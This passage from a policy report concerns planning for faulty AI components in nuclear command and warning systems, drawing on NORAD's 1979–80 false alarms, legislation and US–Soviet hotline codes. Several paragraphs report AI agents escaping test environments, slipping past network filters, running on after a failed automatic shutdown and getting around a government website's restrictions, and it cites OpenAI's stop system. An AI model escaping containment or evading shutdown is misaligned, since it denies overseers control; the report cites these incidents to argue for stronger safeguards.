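Other programs may depend on the component too. If a program that fuses sensor data stops sending tracks, a planning tool might keep displaying the last ones it received, and an officer could mistake them for current. Every display that uses the component's output therefore has to show when that output is missing.

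The off switch should work even if the component ignores instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a system called Control Room that can stop any model in its research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's policy document "Managing frontier AI risk", explains that Control Room acts on the machines that run the models, so it works whether or not researchers built a stop function into their own programs.

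### What it costs to switch off

Suppose a command has two independent warning computers, each out of action 1 per cent of the time (an invented figure). Both are down at once 0.01 per cent of the time, or about one minute a week. If engineers remove one for a week, the command has no working computer whenever the other is down, or about 100 minutes that week.

That drawback is worth accepting if the first computer is reporting attacks that aren't happening. It is harder to justify for a program that sometimes predicts a missile's target wrongly but detects launches well. In that case, the command could keep the program for detection and stop showing its target predictions.

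The order of the first two steps also matters. If the fallback takes six minutes to start and the crew isolates the AI first, nobody has a full picture during that time. It is safest to keep the fallback running all the time, so the crew only has to look at a different screen. This costs more because somebody has to maintain two systems.

### A backup that differs

A fallback can do less than the main system and still be good enough. After the second alert of June 1980, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered NORAD to send its warnings from a standby computer, the Mission Essential Backup Unit. Brown wrote in a Department of Defense memo to Carter that the unit used "completely different hardware and software" from the system that had failed. NORAD kept the displays it needed to judge whether an attack was under way, but lost some that helped it assess an attack in detail.

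NORAD probably did not need a computer of a different design to avoid the fault it eventually blamed. One chip had apparently failed, and a second computer of the same model would have had its own chip. But when NORAD switched computers, Brown could describe the cause only as a failure in "the computer hardware or software". If the fault had been in the software, an identical computer would have had it too.

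The case for a fallback with a different design is much stronger with AI, because every copy of a model has the same faults. A command can choose from several kinds of fallback, which protect against different problems.

| Fallback | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the same model | A broken computer | Every fault in the model |
| The previous version | A fault that came with the last update | Older faults and bad input |
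| Another company's model | Some of the first model's faults | Errors that both models make, and bad input |
| A rule-based program | Faults that come from training | Bad input, and attacks its engineers did not foresee |
| Separate sensor displays that people read | Faults in the AI and in the program that fuses the data | Slower work, crews out of practice, and faulty sensors |

The previous version is usually the quickest to restore and is a sensible choice if the trouble began with an update. For a missile-warning program, the options in the last two rows give better protection, and a command could have both.

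NORAD's backup also shared more with the main computer than Brown's phrase suggests. Hart and Goldwater list a bypass, planned for March 1983, to get critical warning data to both computers if the communications segment failed. Both therefore seem to have depended on that segment in normal use. According to the GAO, the segment was the most critical part of the system, and in May 1981 the mountain complex still had no uninterruptible power supply for its critical computers. Either weakness could have made both computers fail at once.

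### Warning the people who saw it

Officers may still be acting on output they saw before the crew isolated the component, so the command needs an automatic record of every person and machine that received each output. The command should tell these recipients which output to disregard, from what time, and what to use instead. For example, a warning centre could tell every post to ignore the fusion program's tracks since 2:10 a.m., and add that the satellites and radars are working and show no missiles.

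An error is harder to correct when nobody has noticed it for months. By then, other analysts may have quoted a faulty AI summary in their own reports without mentioning its origin, as happened when a chatbot's answer about a Chinese ship became a standard intelligence report. If each report listed the AI outputs it drew on, staff could search for every report that depended on a faulty one instead of relying on memory.

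### What to keep

To investigate an AI fault properly, engineers need to know what the component was doing at the time. This includes its input, its output, the exact version of the model, its settings and the instructions it received. If the component is a language model that searches documents, they also need the documents as they stood at that moment, because a file corrected afterwards would hide the cause.

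NORAD analysed recordings of its data from 3 June 1980, according to *3/6 June False Indications*. A command using AI should also record continuously, because a crew facing a missile warning has no time to save files, and restarting a program may erase what it held in memory. The command should also keep a working copy of every version of the model that has been in service. Otherwise, a supplier's update could replace the faulty version before anyone had examined it.

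### Looking for the fault somewhere else

Because NORAD looked for its fault on the live system, false numbers kept reaching the other command posts, and on 6 June bomber crews went to their aircraft in response. A separate test facility, opened in September, let engineers do this work without alarming anyone. An AI component needs the same kind of facility, with a copy of the model, the recorded data and no connection to the command posts.

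Investigators had a great deal to do even though the suspected part was a physical object. Hart and Goldwater list an audit of the Honeywell equipment and an air force check of more than 3,000 wires, which found and corrected wiring errors. Four teams, including a Colorado laboratory and the Air Force Academy's chemists, examined tarnish connected with the suspected chip, and all concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure. One of the teams, from the contractor Ford Aerospace, blamed the chip itself.

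An AI model may have no single faulty part that engineers can replace, as they could a chip. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and it can give a wrong answer without any one of them being broken. Engineers may find which inputs trigger the fault without ever learning why. The procedure therefore has to let a commander restrict the component or retire it permanently.

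### Faults that do not come back

Engineers cannot always reproduce a fault to examine it. NORAD had this problem with its failure of November 1979, which involved ordinary software. Faults in language models can also be hard to reproduce because many of these models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

Suppose a model answers a particular question wrongly once in every 200 attempts. An engineer who repeats the question once will almost certainly get a correct answer and may conclude that nothing is wrong. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error, the engineer must repeat the question about 600 times. The engineer can do that with a copy of the model if the exact question and settings were kept.

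Waiting to see whether a fault returns is a weaker test. NORAD's false numbers appeared on three days in ten, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. If a fault appears at random at a rate of *r* times a day, the chance of a quiet spell lasting *t* days is:

e^(−*rt*)

At NORAD's rate of 0.3 a day, an unrepaired fault would go ten days without appearing only 5 per cent of the time, so ten days without it would be fairly good evidence of a repair. For a fault that appears once a year, equally good evidence would take three years. No command would wait that long, and the supplier would probably have changed the model several times by then. Engineers must therefore recreate the conditions that set off a rare fault, or assume that it is still there and limit what the component may do.

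### A repaired model is a new model

Retraining an AI model to remove one fault can change its answers to questions unrelated to the fault, whereas replacing a chip leaves the rest of a computer as it was. The repaired model might stop reporting missiles that don't exist but also become slower to report real ones. Test results from before the repair are then only a rough guide to how the model will perform, and the crew may have learned habits that suited the old version.

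Ordinary software can have a milder form of this problem. In 1985 the GAO found that NORAD's software was difficult to change because its designers had not separated the system's functions. False events also continued, even though NORAD had addressed the problems behind them. A commander could make AI easier to repair by using several small programs, each with one job. Engineers could then replace the program that classifies radar tracks without changing the one that writes summaries.

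First repairs often fail. NORAD's software trap of June 1980 did not stop the error from recurring three days later. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but in September another agent got out. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocks.

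A component should therefore earn its way back in stages:

1. Engineers replay the input that set off the fault, and many variations of it, on a separate copy.
2. They repeat every earlier test, including simulated real attacks, to see what else the repair has changed.
3. They connect the component to live data for some weeks but hide its output from the crew, and compare it with the fallback.
4. Crews practise with the new version and learn how it differs.
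5. An officer who had no part in the repair decides whether it returns, and with what limits.

The sequence would take weeks or months, and commanders without their usual displays will want to shorten it. *3/6 June False Indications* stated that the backup would stay in use until NORAD could verify the fixes to its main system, but did not define what counted as verified. It is better to set that standard before a fault occurs, when nobody is pressing to restore the system.

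OpenAI does something similar before it allows wider use of a model. According to 日本時事新聞, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards, and one test replays records of past programming work to measure how the model tends to behave. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to repair the model that escaped in September and planned to train a new one from scratch. A warning centre could make the same decision only if its fallback could do the job until a replacement was ready.

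### Crews who no longer know the old way

A fallback that depends on people gets worse if they stop using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, warns that over-reliance on automation could erode skills and lead to panic if the AI failed. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, also lists deskilling among the risks. These are informed opinions, and neither project measured how fast a warning officer loses the ability to read raw sensor data.

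Too few staff may be a bigger problem than forgotten skills. Suppose six officers compare radar and satellite tracks by hand, and a new AI program lets two do the work. If the command moves the other four to different jobs, the remaining two can't run the old procedure during an attack, even if they are well practised. Commanders who count on a manual fallback must keep enough people to operate it, which reduces the saving that justified the AI.

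The workshop's participants thought much of the American nuclear command system was too old to support AI immediately, so before installing an AI component, designers still have time to plan how to remove it.

### Who may touch the model

Commercial companies build many of the models that armed forces use, and a command may need their help to repair one. Little is public about what the contracts allow. The best-documented case is Maven, a targeting system outside NC3 that the American military used in Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how Palantir runs Maven, which contains many separate models, including Anthropic's Claude. In March the Pentagon ordered Maven's transfer from its mapping agency to its AI office.

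A fault in Claude could therefore involve Anthropic, Palantir, the AI office and the command that used the output. There appears to be no public information on which of them may halt, update or inspect the model on a classified network, or on who must report a fault to whom. Defense One infers that Claude is an add-on to Maven, because Maven's main functions are older than any language model and Claude mostly helps the other parts work together. If so, the military could remove Claude and keep Maven, although staff who had always worked through Claude would need to know how to work without it.

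The GAO blamed divided responsibility, along with unsuitable standard computers, for years of delay to NORAD's nuclear warning computer system in the 1970s. The system had eight contractors and four air force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The commander asked the air force three times, without success, to move the programme's managers nearby. The GAO did not blame the contracts for the system's false alarms, so the case is evidence about slow development and repair, not about what causes faults.

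NORAD's unsuitable computers also illustrate a risk of using general-purpose AI. The air force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use the same equipment and software as other commands. NORAD then spent nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software resources, making that software fast enough for missile warning. A command that adapts an office chatbot for nuclear work could face similar costs every time the supplier releases a new version.

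A contract for AI in NC3 could divide the powers as suggested below. No government is known to have adopted this division.

| Power | Who would hold it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the model | The crew on duty | The supplier's staff may be asleep or lack clearance. |
| Update it | The supplier offers a new version, and the command tests and installs it | The model cannot change without the crew's knowledge. |
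| Inspect it | The command's engineers, with cleared staff from the supplier | The logs are secret, but only the supplier may know how it trained the model. |
| Report a fault | Both, within a fixed number of hours | Either may find the fault first. |

A supplier should not be able to switch off its model remotely in a warning centre, because the company could then interrupt the watch for missiles, and a hacker who broke into the company might be able to do the same. The supplier might want that power in case it discovers a dangerous flaw, but requiring it to tell the command at once would give nearly the same protection without the risk.

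Inspection will be harder to agree on. A company may regard its training data and methods as trade secrets, and it may have few engineers with the right clearance. The command could at least insist on its own copy of every version and the right to test each one without limit. Neither requires the company to reveal how it made the model.

### Thirty-five seconds

The AI companies' own incidents show how fast a specialist organisation can stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because machines store their permission to run for a short time before rechecking it, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

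Thirty-five seconds would be quick enough for most purposes in NC3, but that time is measured from when somebody gives the order. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the network's filters to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, TechSpot reports, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A delay that long in NC3 would exceed the flight time of an intercontinental missile, which is about thirty minutes.

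OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop the models if Control Room itself breaks down. This is right for research because a stopped experiment can be restarted later. If a warning centre did the same, it would lose its AI display whenever the shutdown switch failed, and an enemy could shut off the display by attacking the switch. If a filter for missile tracks fails, the unfiltered tracks should go straight to the crew. But a maintenance agent can safely stop, because repair records can be completed later.

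The companies have been much slower to tell outsiders. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent to a police website in Philadelphia. Neither delay would be acceptable in NC3, because other posts might be relying on the same faulty version in the meantime.

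OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company detects and triages incidents, investigates and responds to them, and reports them externally. According to 日本時事新聞, the company investigates every safeguard failure, even a harmless one, and any employee can propose making an incident public. A nuclear command could adopt the rule about harmless failures, because a fault that produced a false track nobody believed may later produce a convincing one.

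These procedures rely on the company being able to see what its models do. On a classified network, the supplier may have no access to the logs, so the crew would have to notice the fault and describe it. Secrecy may then keep that description from the engineers who could explain the fault. In June 1980, Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would pursue its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". A command that handled AI faults the same way would need engineers at the supplier who have security clearance and are allowed to be told about the faults.

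## What do laws and policies require, and who checks the plans?

No known American law requires nuclear commanders to prepare for a faulty AI component. Published laws and pledges mostly protect human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They leave it to military instructions, many of them secret, to specify how crews detect a fault, switch off the component and report what happened.

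### What Congress has enacted

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year to set military policy and spending limits. In section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, it declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which lists three areas of concern: how the weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

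Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA contains no duty to detect faults, train crews, provide an off switch or record incidents. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, presents it as the first American policy on AI in NC3 and as ensuring that final authorisation stays with people. The first description is generous because the Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and the second because the section names no responsible official, sets no deadline and requires no report to Congress.

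The section's principle also applies too late to guard against false warnings. It protects "execution of decisions by the President", which comes after the president has decided, so a false warning that persuades a president to launch would not violate it. The section mentions early warning only as one of the things AI might help to secure, then gives general advice to take care that AI does not make strategic assets easier to compromise. A lawyer could argue that a false AI warning undermines "nuclear safeguards" in the broad sense, but the section is not specific enough for people on watch to work out what to do.

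The next year's act added little on this subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the nuclear provisions of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025. These include a permanent minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles and an earlier date for a new cruise missile, but the overview lists nothing on AI. The act's AI provisions are general. LawAI, a legal research group, highlights a framework for assessing and overseeing the Pentagon's AI models and a steering committee on the future of AI. The framework might cover a model in a warning centre, though Congress did not write it for that purpose.

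### A weapons directive and an adoption strategy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. It requires realistic testing, training that teaches operators what the system can and cannot do, displays that show its status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Commanders must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

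That list includes most of what a plan for AI failures needs. But the directive is about weapons, and a program that merges satellite and radar tracks does not select a target or fire anything, so it can fall outside the directive even if a president relies on it when deciding whether to launch.

The military AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, aims to get AI into use quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, describes it as an "AI-First" strategy that treats adoption as a race. One of the strategy's aims is to give the armed forces the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A warning centre that ran each new version alongside its fallback for some weeks, and then retrained its crews, could not meet that deadline. The Pentagon may never apply the deadline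 to nuclear warning, but a written exception would be safer, because without one an officer who wants more time would have to argue against department policy.

### The bills for fiscal 2027

Two drafts of the fiscal 2027 act would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version in June. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to let operators intervene or shut them down, to have a fail-safe that restores manual control, and to give the people in charge enough data to monitor them. The military would keep records of how the systems selected targets, and a central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

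The Senate text also bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike section 1638, this is a real prohibition, but neither provision covers a program that wrongly reports an attack, since that program doesn't decide to launch. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

Training gets less attention than hardware. The Senate Armed Services Committee would require a study, led by a senior official, of how AI affects the essential skills of military personnel. The study could provide some of the missing evidence on whether crews forget how to work without AI. In the same summary, the committee directs the Pentagon to build a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" and to write security standards for them.

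A House subcommittee proposed a different approach in May. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to rewrite its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That wording could cover missile-warning software, so this is the more useful proposal for NC3. The new policy would have to address testing, human involvement, auditing and rapid retesting, but the Pentagon would set the specific requirements.

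Neither version was law by early December. The House passed its act 216 to 212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). The Senate's vote to take up its own bill failed that month 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In December the House drew up a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), so any of these provisions could still change or be dropped.

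### What other governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects public statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. It lists nothing from Israel or North Korea. None of the statements it quotes contains a procedure for a malfunction.

The best-known statement is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It covers the decision itself, whereas Congress wrote section 1638 to protect the steps that carry it out. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) overlooks this difference and treats the two as the same policy.

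The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022. Their joint paper covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision, so it includes the warning stage, as Cotton's 2025 promise did. In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the American pledge as a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The new wording rules out exceptions more firmly but drops "all actions critical to". The administration may have meant no change, but under a literal reading, one person anywhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy the pledge.

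Russia told other governments this year that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It has also opposed putting terms such as "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Engineers need these properties to find faults, but any agreement that Russia would sign might well leave them out. China's white paper of November 2025 makes people ultimately responsible and puts "all relevant weapons systems" under human control. India promises the same for decisions about nuclear weapons, and Britain refers to "human political control". Pakistan's statement is odd because it supports a principle to which "some states" have committed themselves and urges the others to follow.

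Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition includes the wider infrastructure for warning, planning and decisions. They find broad agreement that people should keep control, but no state has clearly defined which actions this control covers.

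Russia and Pakistan gave their views in response to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, which covers military AI in general. In 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution, specifically about the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind states.

The table shows what each document expressly requires. For the House draft, "open" means that the Pentagon would decide.

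| Document | Notice faults | Train for them | Switch off | Report incidents | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (law) | No | No | No | No | Carrying out the president's decision |
| Directive 3000.09 (binds the Pentagon, for weapons) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No central system | "Appropriate" judgement over force |
| January 2026 AI strategy (Pentagon policy) | No | No | No | No | No nuclear rule |
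| Senate committee text (bill) | Yes | Study of skills only | Yes | Yes | AI may not decide to launch |
| House subcommittee text (bill) | Open | Open | Open | Yes | Open |
| US–China statement, 2024 (political) | No | No | No | No | The decision to use |
| Other national pledges (political) | No | No | No | No | Human control, in varying words |
| UN resolutions (not binding) | No | No | No | No | Human control |

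The only requirements for detection, training and shut-off already in force come from one directive, which may not apply to a warning screen.

### Would anyone have to report it?

The American armed forces already have code words for reporting nuclear incidents, set out in a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual and in the services' own rules. They sort events mainly by what happened to a weapon:

- Nucflash: an event that could start a nuclear war, such as an unauthorised launch towards another nuclear-armed country.
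- Broken Arrow: an accident with a nuclear weapon that does not create a risk of war, such as a fire, a loss or a release of radioactive material.
- Empty Quiver: the theft, seizure or loss of a weapon.
- Bent Spear: a significant incident that is less serious than these, such as a breach of the rules for handling weapons.
- Dull Sword: a minor incident or a defect in a weapon or its supporting equipment.

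A further term, Faded Giant, covers military reactors and other radiological accidents.

Some AI faults would fit existing reporting categories. The published definition of Nucflash includes events in which a missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or suffers interference, in a way that appears threatening and could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI display showing 200 missiles could meet that definition until somebody showed the warning was false. If an AI maintenance agent marked a broken missile part as repaired, the unit could report a Dull Sword once it found the defect, although the report would probably describe the part and not the software.

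Other faults have no obvious category. Suppose a filter discards the track of a foreign missile test, and an officer notices an hour later. Nothing looked threatening and no weapon was involved. The same is true if an intelligence summary contains an invented sentence about bombers and an analyst deletes it in time. Crews may log both faults under rules for faulty equipment or software, but the nuclear categories would not group them together. A command most needs to count failures like these, because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm, yet NORAD kept no records of its computers' false data before June 1980.

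A separate category for AI anomalies would therefore be more useful than stretching the old ones. The House Armed Services Committee text could serve as a template, since it would require the Pentagon to record and fix incidents and vulnerabilities from development and testing through to operation. Another bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026, published on GovInfo, lists events that a weapons officer would be unlikely to think of, including deceptive behaviour by a model, evasion of safeguards and discovered backdoors.

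A workable minimum might be to require reports of any output that led someone to dispute the AI, switch it off or correct a message already sent, and of any missed detection that another source exposed. If crews had to report every output they could not explain, a busy warning centre might file hundreds of reports a week and nobody would read them. Reporting only confirmed errors would leave out the cases that engineers never solved. NC3 would need its own secret register, with a stripped-down version of each report for other users of the same model.

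### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review comprehensively and independently examines the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. In December 1990, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up an outside committee to conduct one, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The committee examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and reliably carry out a valid order, and it recommended changes. In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered a new review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems.

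Kirkpatrick's two questions correspond to negative and positive control. Neither question covers false warnings, so a review of AI must also examine how leaders form their beliefs.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for such reviews, called in September for a new generation of them in every nuclear-armed country. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the appeal, argues that AI weakens three assumptions earlier reviews may have relied on: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. She also wants reviewers to look beyond NC3 to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, where AI is arriving sooner.

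That wider scope is right in principle, since the false report about the Chinese ship came from outside NC3, but it makes the job much bigger. A sensible review would begin by listing every AI component whose output can reach a nuclear decision within, say, an hour, and identifying who reads that output. Reviewers could then ask for documents showing each component's intervention criterion, fallback and last drill, and report any missing document as a finding.

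### A federal risk assessment

A review every decade or two would be too slow for software that changes every few months. The Federation of American Scientists memo on a risk assessment framework proposes more routine testing of AI components for NC3 and for the care of the warheads. Assessors would measure how often a model makes up information, using data similar to what it would process in service, some of it highly sensitive. They would watch people use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also use known methods to attack both the model and its operators, to see how each reacts.

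The second test is the most valuable, because existing experiments on whether people catch AI errors have rarely used serving crews. It is also the easiest to do badly, because a crew will be more careful than usual during a two-day visit. Assessors would need to plant faults over months.

Under the memo, STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would carry out the framework. The digital office and the research agency DARPA would also get seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes between the defence and energy departments. The digital office has the expertise, but it is also responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. Under the House draft, its chief would run a new framework for the "rapid" deployment of models. Officials should not have to choose between meeting their own deployment targets and failing a model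 that STRATCOM wants. The office could run the tests, as long as somebody else decides whether the component has passed.

### Are the existing nuclear rules enough?

One can reasonably argue that NC3 needs no special rules for AI, because most nuclear safety rules apply regardless of what caused a failure. Two people must be present whether a launch message comes from a general or a faulty program, and two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack whatever software they use. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction requires a warning station to stop false data from going out, whether a chip or a neural network produced them. Such rules do not go out of date when the technology changes, and more than half a century has passed under them without an accidental nuclear war. Rules written for today's language models might also distract crews from simpler safeguards.

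Williams replies that such rules assume a system that behaves as its designers intended. This is a little unfair to the older engineers, who knew that equipment breaks. NORAD's computers did not behave as designed in 1979 or 1980, and the existing safeguards still worked. The argument is stronger when applied to how people recognise and repair a failure. Engineers can compare what conventional equipment did with a specification, but there may be no specification for what a machine-learning model should have concluded from a faint signal.

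An engineer who certifies a radio can expect the next one off the production line to behave the same way, but approval of an AI model covers only the version tested and conditions like those in the tests.

The old rules cover fairly well what to do after somebody identifies a false output. They are weaker on how to notice one and how to tell whether the repaired model is safe. AI can also undermine one of the old rules, two-sensor confirmation, if one program processes the data from both sensors. A command could keep its existing rules and add a short AI supplement requiring it to preserve an independent source of evidence, retest after every change, drill with planted faults, and record every dispute.

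### Who checks the checkers

Most of the documents discussed here leave the Pentagon to judge its own compliance. In the Senate text, the main independent check would be the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is part of the department but separate from the people who buy and use its weapons. The Director would have to confirm that AI systems work against adversaries who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepts both the new duty and the cut, most of the required testing may not happen.

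The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting discussed a testing and assurance regime designed for nuclear systems. It would cover models that run on isolated networks and how people and AI perform together. The Federation lists this regime among its options, along with a way to report incidents. The regime would give auditors something definite to inspect. The GAO could do the auditing, as it did in the 1980s when it examined NORAD's computers and published its criticism. It would now need AI specialists with nuclear clearances, who are scarce, and access to both the supplier's and the military's test records.

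Auditors would also have to look at more components than they might like. Suppose an inventory lists 40 AI components, and four of them have a fallback that does not work. If auditors pick 10 at random, the chance that they miss all four is:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

They would have a 30 per cent chance of giving the command a clean report. With 20 components, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. It would make sense to inspect every component that feeds missile warning and sample the rest, such as maintenance tools.

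The auditors should also choose the day of the test, because a command that knows when they are coming can rehearse the fallback the week before. An unannounced simulator test, with a fault that the crew's own instructors have not seen, would be better. Most of the results would have to stay secret, since an attacker could exploit a list of faults that crews miss. But the government could publish how many components it had inspected, how many had a working fallback, and how many of the previous year's faults had not been fixed.

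## What should other governments be told during a malfunction?

A government can keep an AI fault secret and still alarm a rival, because the rival may see how the crews respond. After a false warning of attack in November 1979, the United States launched fighters and the president's airborne command post. After another in June 1980, bomber crews started their engines. A Soviet officer who saw this and didn't know about the computer fault might have concluded that the United States was preparing to strike first, because a country planning an attack would also protect its leaders and bombers from retaliation.

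In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American false alert could start a "chain reaction" among Soviet duty officers. According to the National Security Archive, an official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards like America's. It is unclear whether Soviet sensors detected the 1979 alert. Moscow's complaint about it relied on news reports.

### Three weeks to answer Brezhnev

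Four days after the false alarm, the Soviet ambassador brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message for President Carter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. In the text, which Vance (1979) passed on that day, Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was also worried by reports that nobody had told Carter or his defence secretary about it. He wanted errors excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent", and added that people had made the decisions, whatever the computer had done.

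*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how, in January 1978, a Soviet radar commander ran the combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre, and officers called off the alarm seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the Soviet warning system treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as real.

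American officials disagreed about how to answer Brezhnev's message. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, told Brzezinski that the message was "not a serious communication" but the start of a propaganda campaign, and pointed out that the Soviet news agency had since taken the same line. He wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, at first opposed sending any reply, and later warned Vance about complacency over false alerts. Odom's suspicion was reasonable, because NATO was about to decide whether to put new American missiles in Europe and Moscow wanted to stop the deployment. But Brezhnev could have been both exploiting the incident and worried by it.

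A State Department official well below Vance's rank replied on 4 December, three weeks after Brezhnev's complaint. The official rejected the complaint as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered that it had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern", not to start an argument.

Washington was also slow to inform its allies. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a telegram sent nineteen days after the alarm, gave American diplomats an account to pass on to NATO governments. It mentioned the fighters but left out the take-off of the president's command aircraft, which was probably the step most likely to worry Moscow. It also said the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert that, according to Scott Sagan, had never happened. If officials could not get the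 details right in nineteen days, a message sent within minutes should include very few details.

### Six code numbers

In the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if someone seemed to be interfering with those systems, when either event could create a risk of war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side had to act in a way that reduced the chance of misunderstanding, but could choose whether to inform the other.

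A 1976 protocol made these warnings faster. Each government held the same six prepared texts, so the sender had to transmit only the word ATOM and a number. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977) reproduces the protocol. The last column below contains an assessment of how well each message would suit a false AI warning.

| Code | Situation | Fit with a false AI warning |
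|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | None, unless a weapon is involved |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems detect unidentified objects | Useful while the crew is still checking |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | Only if someone tampered with the AI |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch sends a missile without a nuclear weapon beyond the sender's territory | None |
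| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident, where the sender wants the other side to explain its actions | Poor, because the fault is the sender's own |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident, where the other side might misread the sender's actions | The closest |

A government that receives code 222, 333 or 555 must urgently send back what it knows. None of the six codes lets a government simply say that a warning was false and that the aircraft the other government can see are precautions. Even 666 refers to a "nuclear incident", an alarming description of a software fault, and the details have to follow separately.

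The codes saved time. In 1977 the hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype. The Pentagon estimated that it could send a short message within five minutes of the president's approval, and that translating an incoming one took about ten. If Soviet translators were equally fast, a newly written American message would have taken about 15 minutes to send and translate. By comparison, the conference in November 1979 took less than six minutes to judge the alarm false.

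### The lines to Moscow

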